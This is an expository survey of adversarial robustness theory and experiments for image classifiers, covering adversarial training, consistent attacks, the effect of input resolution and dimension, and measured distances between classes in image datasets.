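Robust training often lowers accuracy on clean inputs, and more data doesn't always fix this. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on Gaussian classes. The gap is the difference between the two models' losses on unperturbed test data, so it doesn't measure how well adversarial training resists attacks.

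The classifiers are linear, with each weight between −W and W, and the loss is −y(w·x). Let mⱼ be the average of yxⱼ over the training set. Ordinary training gives coordinate j the largest allowed weight, with the same sign as mⱼ. In adversarial training, an l-infinity attack of size ε adds ε|wⱼ| to the loss for each weight wⱼ. Adversarial training therefore keeps the weight on coordinate j if |mⱼ| is above ε and sets it to zero otherwise.

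The table shows the average score on clean data, as a share of the highest possible score, when every coordinate has a class mean of ±1 and a noise level of 6.5.

| Examples n | Ordinary training | Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | Adversarial, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 37% | 36% | 29% |
| 100 | 88% | 77% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99% | 1% |

At ε = 0.5, the gap grows to about 12 percentage points near n = 150 and then closes. Ordinary training benefits from each coordinate as soon as its average has the right sign, but adversarial training benefits only once the average is clearly above ε.

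Chen and colleagues give conditions for both patterns. Suppose all coordinates have the same mean μ and noise level σ. If ε is below μ, the gap is certain to widen while n is less than

max{3/2, 2 log(1/(1 − ε/μ))} · (σ/μ)²,

and it eventually shrinks to zero. As ε approaches μ, the turning point moves towards infinity. If ε is above μ, the gap widens at every n. (The limit in the paper is twice what this calculation gives, but the trends are the same.) When the means differ between coordinates, adversarial training eventually drops those with means below ε, so some of the gap is permanent.

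Robustness is impossible in the case where more data never helps, because an attack with ε above μ can move each class mean past the midpoint in every coordinate, swapping the two classes. So the gap at ε = 1.5 widens because the model is trained against an attack larger than the margin.

The gap can widen without the robust classifier getting worse. At ε = 0.5 its score rises throughout. At ε = 1.5 the score rises until n is a little above 20, after which more data lowers it. These scores don't translate directly into accuracy. With 10,000 coordinates, the classifier trained at ε = 1.5 makes almost no errors on clean data at n = 100, but its error rate reaches about 9% at n = 1,000.

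Chen and colleagues found similar trends in linear regression experiments and for binary data, where the gap oscillates as it grows or shrinks. A follow-up, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), examined the robust model's own performance. According to its title, more data can help, hurt or "double descend", meaning that the error falls, rises and falls again.

### Attacks that preserve the true label

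Some perturbations that change a classifier's answer also change the correct answer. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separated these from attacks that reveal a mistake. In their linear model, the true label of x depends on w*·x, and a perturbation δ is *consistent* if w*·δ = 0, which leaves this value unchanged. This condition is stricter than preserving the label, so the error under consistent attacks is a lower bound on the error under label-preserving attacks. The usual robust error is an upper bound.

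A consistent attack can use only the part of the learned weights ŵ that is perpendicular to w*. In l2, one of length ε exists when

ε‖ŵ⊥‖₂ ≥ |ŵ·x|,

where ŵ⊥ is that perpendicular part. If φ is the angle between the learned and true weights, the shortest consistent perturbation is 1/sin φ times as long as the minimal perturbation.

For the averaging learner at d = 10,000 and σ = 6.5, this factor is 1.01 after one example, 1.8 after 100 and 15 after 10,000. With few examples, an attacker can change the prediction while moving almost parallel to the true boundary. As the number of examples grows, the shortest perturbation points increasingly towards the other class.

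Vilucchio and colleagues also calculated how many inputs are open to a consistent attack. If the inputs are Gaussian with a typical length of 1, the share is

2Φ(ε√d sin φ) − 1.

At an angle of 60°, perturbations of length 0.05 can reach 33% of inputs at d = 100, 67% at d = 500 and 98% at d = 3,072. The share again grows because the distance to the boundary shrinks as d increases. These inputs have no margin and typically lie about 1/√d from any given plane through the origin.

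When the sample size and dimension grow together, both kinds of robust error fall as n/d rises, and the error under consistent attacks falls faster. Simulations at d = 500 agreed with the formulas. In the noiseless case, a consistent l2 attack of size ε causes the same error as an unrestricted one of size ε sin φ. As φ approaches zero, consistent attacks stop adding errors and the ordinary errors vanish too. The usual robust error levels off instead, at 38% for attacks of size 0.5/√d, because that share of inputs is within reach of the true boundary. Much of the robust error in such a model can therefore come from a lack of margin in the data, which more training data can't remove.

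If the true weights can take a continuous range of values, even the best possible estimator stays somewhat misaligned with them at any fixed n/d. Exact recovery is possible above a certain n/d in some cases where the weights are sparse or limited to a few values.

Vilucchio and colleagues then considered a learner trained on p features computed from d hidden variables. In the limit where n, p and d grow together, this is equivalent to training a two-layer network whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. The attacker changes the hidden variables, so when p is larger than d, there are some directions in feature space in which the attacker cannot move the data. Weight in those directions makes a successful attack less likely.

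Unused input coordinates had the opposite effect in the experiments with circles and padded images, because there the attacker could change them directly. Even in the hidden-variable model, extra features can improve overall robustness while making particular groups of inputs more vulnerable, and the trends can reverse when p becomes extremely large.

### Why more examples shortened perturbations on orthogonal data

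The average perturbation on Singla and colleagues' random orthogonal vectors fell by 43% as the number of examples per class rose from 50 to 200. In the Gaussian model, more examples make the averaging learner more robust. These results are compatible because the first is about training examples and the second is about new ones.

Both datasets have a similar structure. A Gaussian example, multiplied by its label, is

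yᵢxᵢ = θ* + σgᵢ,

where gᵢ is random noise. In high dimensions the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal as long as n is much smaller than d. Each example therefore combines a shared direction with one of its own, just as in Singla and colleagues' third dataset. At σ = 6.5 the shared part is 0.15 times as long as the individual part, which corresponds roughly to p = 0.15 there.

The averaging learner's boundary is about

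√d · √(1 + σ²/n)

from each training example in l2, while its average distance from new examples, counted as negative on the wrong side, is about

√d / √(1 + σ²/n).

The product of the two distances is always d, so one falls as the other rises. For d = 10,000 and σ = 6.5 they are:

| Examples n | Distance from training examples | Average distance from new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 229 | 44 |
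| 100 | 119 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 102 | 98 |

With few training examples, the weights contain much of each example's own noise, which pushes the boundary away from that example but not from a new example with different noise. As n grows, each training example influences the weights less, and the shared direction makes up more of them.

At p = 0, orthogonal vectors have no shared part, so each additional vector only adds a direction for the network to fit. Adding vectors therefore shrinks the linear margin without helping the network classify new ones, whose labels are unpredictable.

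The clusters that Frei and colleagues analysed are an intermediate case. Examples from a new cluster add a direction to fit, while further examples from an existing cluster only help average out the noise around its mean. Their bound on the perturbation therefore depends on the number of clusters, not the number of examples.

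## The same images at higher resolution

A photograph with 400 pixels per side has 39 times as many coordinates as a 64-pixel copy of it, but both show the same scene. Comparing networks trained on the two sizes is a more natural way to vary the input dimension than surrounding digits with a grey border, but the results are harder to interpret because the larger picture contains detail that the smaller one lacks. In 2018 Shafahi and colleagues avoided this problem by enlarging digits without adding detail. They also proved a theorem about images in general, which at first seems to imply that larger images are harder to classify robustly.

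### Classes spread over a cube

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every image is a point in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Suppose a classifier assigns at most half of this cube to some class. Let U be the highest density of that class, on a scale where a uniform distribution over the cube has density 1. Shafahi and colleagues proved that a random image of the class is either misclassified or within an l2 distance ε of a different label with probability at least

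1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the proof gives π.)

The proof transfers the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the cube. Applying Φ, the normal distribution function, to each coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector produces a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so this map shrinks every distance by at least a factor of √(2π). In Gaussian space, the points within a distance t of any set with probability ½ have total probability at least Φ(t). The points within ε of any set that fills half the cube therefore make up at least Φ(√(2π)·ε) of its volume. The formula above is a simpler approximation to this bound.

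The dimension d doesn't appear in the bound. If two classes each fill half the cube, U is 2, and at least 98.6% of images are either misclassified or within an l2 distance of 1 of a point that gets the other label. Two random points in the cube are typically 23 apart at d = 3,072. Since the l2 distance stays fixed, the per-pixel perturbation falls as 1/√d, from 0.018 at d = 3,072 to 0.0026 at d = 150,528.

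A similar theorem limits the number of coordinates an attacker has to change. For the same two classes, changing 136 coordinates (4.4%) is enough for 99% of images when each image has 3,072 coordinates, and changing 950 (0.6%) is enough when each has 150,528. The l-infinity version is much weaker. A classifier that splits the cube at the midpoint of one coordinate has only a fraction 2ε of each class within ε of its boundary. An attack of size 8/255, which is common in tests on colour images, would reach about 6% of the images whatever the dimension d.

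Like the sphere theorem, these guarantees fail when the density bound U is large, and U can be enormous in high dimensions. Suppose a class fills a cube with sides of 0.9 instead of 1. At d = 3,072 its density is 0.9⁻³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10¹⁴⁰. The l2 bound is then negative even at ε = 10, almost half the typical distance between random points. So the theorem implies that larger images are more vulnerable per pixel only if U doesn't grow with d, and Shafahi and colleagues argue that this assumption isn't reasonable for images.

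### Enlarged digits

Their example is MNIST with each pixel repeated in a b × b block. They proved that this enlargement multiplies the best attainable l2 robustness by exactly b, by converting a classifier for either image size into a classifier for the other.

Write E(x) for the enlarged copy of a small image x, and A(z) for the small image that results from averaging each block of a large image z. Enlarging a perturbation δ makes b² copies of every entry, so

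‖E(δ)‖₂ = b‖δ‖₂.

For any perturbation η of a large image,

‖A(η)‖₂ ≤ ‖η‖₂ / b,

because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.

Suppose a classifier f for small images keeps its label at x under every perturbation of length up to r. We can classify a large image by averaging each of its blocks and applying f to the result. A perturbation of E(x) with length up to br changes the averaged image by at most r, so the label stays the same. A classifier for large images can therefore be at least b times as robust as one for small images.

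Suppose a classifier g for large images keeps its label at E(x) under any perturbation of length up to R. We can classify a small image by enlarging it and applying g. A perturbation of length up to R/b grows to at most R when enlarged, so the label stays the same. Large images therefore allow at most b times the robustness of small ones.

Enlarging each side of the images by a factor of b multiplies both the attainable l2 robustness and √d by b, so the attainable robustness per pixel doesn't change. By the same argument, the attainable robustness in l-infinity doesn't change. Neither result depends on the images being digits.

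Shafahi and colleagues then trained networks on digits with 28, 56 and 112 pixels per side, changing only the fully connected layer to fit the larger input. After ordinary training, the networks for enlarged digits were far easier to fool in l2, although the attainable l2 robustness had doubled at 56 pixels and quadrupled at 112. After adversarial training, the curve of attack success against perturbation length became twice as wide each time the side length doubled, matching the theorem.

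They suspect that the adversarially trained networks were nearly as robust as any classifier could be, partly because of this scaling and partly because attack success rose abruptly past a threshold. The scaling is weak evidence for that, since any classifier that averages the blocks becomes b times more robust in l2, however poor it was on the small images. It is better evidence that ordinary training, not the data, made networks vulnerable on the enlarged digits. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments with enlarged CIFAR-10 images led to the same conclusion, because strong enough adversarial training removed the effect of size there too.

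Shafahi and colleagues also compared two datasets with nearly the same input dimension. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 coordinates and MNIST enlarged to 56×56 pixels has 3,136, and both have ten classes. Networks on CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, so something other than dimension must cause the difference. Shafahi and colleagues attribute it to complexity. Neighbouring pixels are less alike in CIFAR-10 than in enlarged MNIST, so the CIFAR-10 classes should be more spread out and have a lower U. However, they didn't measure U, and the MNIST classes are also further apart, so a difference in margin could explain the result equally well.

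### Photographs at four resolutions

Repeated pixels are a poor model of a sharper photograph. In June 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead started with large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. The input dimension ranges from 12,288 to 480,000, counting three colour channels. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
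- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

They tested four architectures: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet50, and a classifier on top of CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI trained on captioned web images. Each came in four versions, with ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, or a denoising filter. With three datasets and four image sizes, this makes 192 networks, and each was given images of only one size.

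For each correctly classified image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the label, using an l2 attack that takes small gradient steps and stops as soon as the label changes. They report the mean squared error (MSE) that is enough to change the label of 90% of the images. For the most robust network at each size, this MSE fell 15-fold on VegSeed between 64 and 400 pixels, almost 6-fold on Food-30 and 23-fold on ResynthDB. If the search worked less well on larger images, the true fall was steeper.

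The result looks different in l2. The paper doesn't convert its figures, but the l2 norm is √(d × MSE). The table gives the converted values for ResNet50, with the MSE in millionths.

| Dataset and training | Measure | 64 px | 128 px | 256 px | 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, adversarial | MSE | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 |
| | l2 | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 |
| Food-30, ordinary | MSE | 13.5 | 4.86 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
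| | l2 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| ResynthDB, adversarial | MSE | 51.5 | 8.13 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| | l2 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| ResynthDB, ordinary | MSE | 6.93 | 1.92 | 0.082 | 0.053 |
| | l2 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

On Food-30, the adversarially trained ResNet50 became less robust per pixel but more than twice as robust in l2. On ResynthDB, ResNet50 became less robust by both measures.

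The dimension grows 39-fold from the smallest size to the largest, so the l2 norm rises whenever the MSE falls by less than a factor of 39. On Food-30 it rose for all 16 combinations of architecture and defence. On ResynthDB it rose for all eight combinations with EfficientNet or CLIP, but of the eight with MobileNet or ResNet50, it fell for seven and stayed level for one. These networks classified the same pictures, so the data alone can't explain why robustness in l2 rose for some architectures and fell for others.

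The CLIP results also cast doubt on dimension as the cause. These networks resize every picture to 224×224, so the encoder receives 150,528 coordinates at every resolution. The MSE still fell 6.5-fold on Food-30 with ordinary training. A 400-pixel picture shrunk to 224 pixels keeps fine detail that a 64-pixel picture stretched to that size lacks. This detail, or the attacker's control over it, may therefore matter more than the number of coordinates the encoder receives.

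Networks trained on larger images were usually more accurate on clean images, so under very small attacks they could still classify more images correctly than networks trained on smaller ones.

Forcing a network to give one chosen label takes a larger perturbation than changing the label to any other. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to such targeted attacks and proved that, for bounded U, the extra perturbation becomes negligible relative to the whole as d grows. On Food-30, the MSE of a targeted attack was 3.6 times that of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400, which fits the predicted trend. The measurements fit the theorem's explanation less well. It allows for a fixed extra l2 distance, about 1.0 if 30 classes share the cube equally, but the measured difference grew from 1.7 at 64 pixels to 3.2 at 400.

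### What the margin alone would predict

Suppose networks always learned the same share of the available margin. Robustness would then follow the distance between the classes as the resolution changed. The averaging inequality limits how that distance can change. If a small image is the block average of a large one, two large images are at least as far apart per pixel as their small copies. Extra detail can only add to the distance. (This is approximate for the 2026 datasets, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the images by bilinear interpolation, which isn't exactly block averaging.)

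If margin alone determined robustness, the MSE needed for an attack would therefore stay level or rise with resolution. Robustness in l2 would rise by at least the ratio of the side lengths, which is 6.25-fold from 64 to 400 pixels. The largest rise among the 32 combinations on Food-30 and ResynthDB was only 2.8-fold.

The theorems about untrained networks suggest a different baseline, in which the MSE should fall 39-fold, because with random weights the l2 distance to the boundary stays roughly constant for images of a given brightness. On Food-30, the MSE fell between 5-fold and 28-fold, which is between the two predictions. On ResynthDB, it fell between 6-fold and 342-fold. A fall of more than 39-fold must have some further cause. One possible cause is that image generators leave faint traces in the fine detail, and a network that relies on these traces has a small margin. Malekzadeh Goradel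 and colleagues similarly suggest that the effect may be stronger where classification depends on weaker cues.

The networks therefore probably learned a smaller share of the available margin at higher resolution. Confirming this would require knowing the available margin, and the 2026 study didn't measure class separation at any resolution. The study describes it as generally intractable to assess whether classes of real images are both compact and well separated. That is true of the full distribution of possible images, but one can still compute the distances between the images in a dataset and use them to work out how the learned share of the margin changes with resolution.

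### Measured distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, computed such distances for four image datasets. After removing a handful of duplicated or very noisy images, they measured the l-infinity distance between the closest two training images with different labels. One SVHN image, for example, appears twice with different labels, which would have made the class separation zero.

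The table compares the attack size with half the closest distance, which is the most robustness the data allow. It also gives the networks' accuracy on test images under a strong attack. The last column gives the best result among several robust training methods.

| Dataset | Closest pair | Half of that | Attack size | Ordinary training | Best robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 | 81% | 99% |
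| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 0% | 50% |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 1% | 59% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 4% | 82% |

In every dataset, the classes are far enough apart to allow perfect accuracy under these attacks. But class separation is a poor guide to how accurate the networks were under attack. Half the distance between the closest images of different classes is 3.4 times the attack size on CIFAR-10 and only 1.5 times on SVHN, yet the best CIFAR-10 network was less accurate than the best SVHN network.

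The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network also misclassified all its training images under attack. Its learned margin in l-infinity was therefore below 0.031 at each of them, although the data allow at least 0.106. The learned margin fell short in the same way on orthogonal data and clusters.

Adversarial training failed on new images instead, as Schmidt and colleagues had also found. It reached about 91% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 42% on test images. When Yang and colleagues included the test images in robust training, a network of the same design reached 99.99% on those images under attack. The architecture can therefore represent a boundary that is far enough from all the images. The network lacked information about where to put the boundary around images it wasn't trained on.

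Yang and colleagues conclude that nothing in these datasets forces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They acknowledge that they measured distances in finite datasets, not in the underlying distributions. This limitation matters because the average distances changed little when they gave the images random labels. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.476 with random labels and 0.479 with the real ones. The two averages differed by less than 2% on SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, and by about 10% on MNIST.

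Most of the measured distance is therefore there because any two images are far apart, not because the classes form distinct groups. Even with random labels, the closest images with different labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are more than twice the attack size apart, so a robust classifier exists for the randomly labelled images too, but it would be useless on new images.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a theoretical example of the same problem. In its family of data distributions, the sign of one coordinate always gives the correct label, so a learner can find a linear classifier that is perfect on clean data. Every distribution in the family also has a classifier that is perfect under attack. The paper argues that these two facts are not enough to make the robust classifier learnable from data.

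A more direct test of the margin would hold the input size fixed and move the classes apart. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, came close to this. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each of three datasets with the same input size, 11 classes, and 1,000 training images per class:

- In the "style" dataset, the classes are ten photo-editing presets and the unedited original, all applied to the same photographs. Images of different classes can be closer together than images of the same class.
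- The "content" dataset has 11 ordinary ImageNet categories.
- In the "band" dataset, every pixel is random, but each class has its own range of brightness. Images of different classes are further apart on average than images of the same class.

Robustness was lowest on the style dataset and highest on the band dataset. The datasets ranked in the same order by their ratio of between-class to within-class distance. Robustness also fell when Li and colleagues made the brightness bands overlap.

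The band classes differ at every pixel, so high dimension need not reduce robustness, as in the earlier example where the class means differ in every coordinate. Neighbouring bands are 23 brightness levels apart on average, so an attacker has to change every pixel by about 0.046 to reach the boundary of a classifier that uses mean brightness.

The experiment supports the idea that distance between classes matters, but it doesn't measure how much. Li and colleagues ranked the datasets by the ratio without calculating it for any of them. The tasks also differ in much besides distance, since recognising an editing style requires different features from recognising an object. They used only the fast gradient sign method, which is a weak attack. They suggest generating images with a specified ratio as a more rigorous test.

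### Compact classes

A few unusual images can determine the distance between the closest pair. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) gives conditions for robustness that allow for such images.

They scale the data to lie in a ball of radius 1. Let R be the region that a classifier assigns to some class, and let S be the part of R where no perturbation of length up to ε changes the label. Then R contains S together with everything within ε of it. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the dth root of the volume of this enlarged set is at least the dth root of the volume of S plus that of a ball of radius ε. Since R is no larger than the unit ball,

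vol(R)^(1/d) ≥ vol(S)^(1/d) + ε · vol(R)^(1/d),

and so

vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)^d · vol(R) ≤ e^(−εd) · vol(R).

If a classifier's error rate under attack is at most δ, at least one class must have at least 1 − δ of its images in such a set S. At d = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, S fills less than 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the region around it. Pal and colleagues call such a class *concentrated*. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer *localised*, which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

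A robust classifier therefore requires localisation, but localisation doesn't guarantee that one exists, because all the classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues define a stronger condition. Each class k has a set Sₖ that contains all but a share δ of the class's images, and at most a share γ of the class's images are within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Under this condition, there is a classifier whose error rate under attacks of size ε is at most δ + γ. It gives the label k to every point within ε of Sₖ, except points that are also within ε of another class's set.

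If δ and γ are zero, this just requires the classes to be more than 2ε apart. The definition puts no limit on the volume of the sets, so the classifier's robustness comes from the distance between them. Robustness then implies small volume, by the Brunn–Minkowski argument.

If a classifier is allowed to fail on a few images, it can be robust even when the classes touch. Pal and colleagues give an example on a sphere, with one class in a small cap of radius 0.1, measured along the surface, and the other spread evenly over the rest. The classes touch, so their class separation is zero. But the first class is concentrated near the centre of the cap, with distances from the centre spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so half of its images are at least 0.05 from the edge in any dimension. In high dimensions, almost all of the second class is far from the cap. If the classes are equally common, an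 attack of size 0.01 therefore succeeds on only about 5% of images. The earlier bound for classes on a sphere gives no guarantee here, because the density at the centre of the cap is infinite.

In another of their examples, two classes fill thin slabs that cross at right angles, one around x₁ = 0 and the other around x₂ = 0. The classes overlap where the slabs cross, so they again have no separation. The error rate under an attack of size ε is still at most about 2ε in any dimension.

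In 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how localised real image classes are. For each class, they found the principal directions of variation and drew the smallest box, aligned with those directions, that contains every image. Their measure is

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / d,

so e^(−λ) is the geometric mean of the lengths of the box's sides. They did this only for sizes from 32 to 96 pixels, because the calculation needs more images than coordinates. The table gives λ for the average class and for all the classes together.

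| Dataset | Average class, 32 px | Average class, 96 px | All classes, 32 px | All classes, 96 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

For the average VegSeed class, the typical side of the box shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05 as the images grow. A class in such a box has a density U of at least e^(λd), so the cube theorem gives no guarantee unless the MSE is above roughly λ/π. With λ = 0.80, that threshold is about 0.25. An attacker allowed that much error could turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle. The attacks on the 192 networks succeeded with an MSE below 0.001, so the cube theorem doesn't explain their success.

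The values of λ are rough estimates. To have enough images, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. VegSeed has only 300 originals per class. At 96 pixels, each image has 27,648 coordinates. With barely more images than coordinates, the thinnest directions of a class look thinner than they are.

A high λ is also weak evidence that the classes are separate. The box for a whole dataset is nearly as localised as the box for a single class, and its λ rises with resolution in much the same way. Any set of photographs should show this, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases. Repeating every pixel in a block, as in the enlarged digits, would give a box with zero volume and an infinite λ without increasing the distance per pixel between any two classes.
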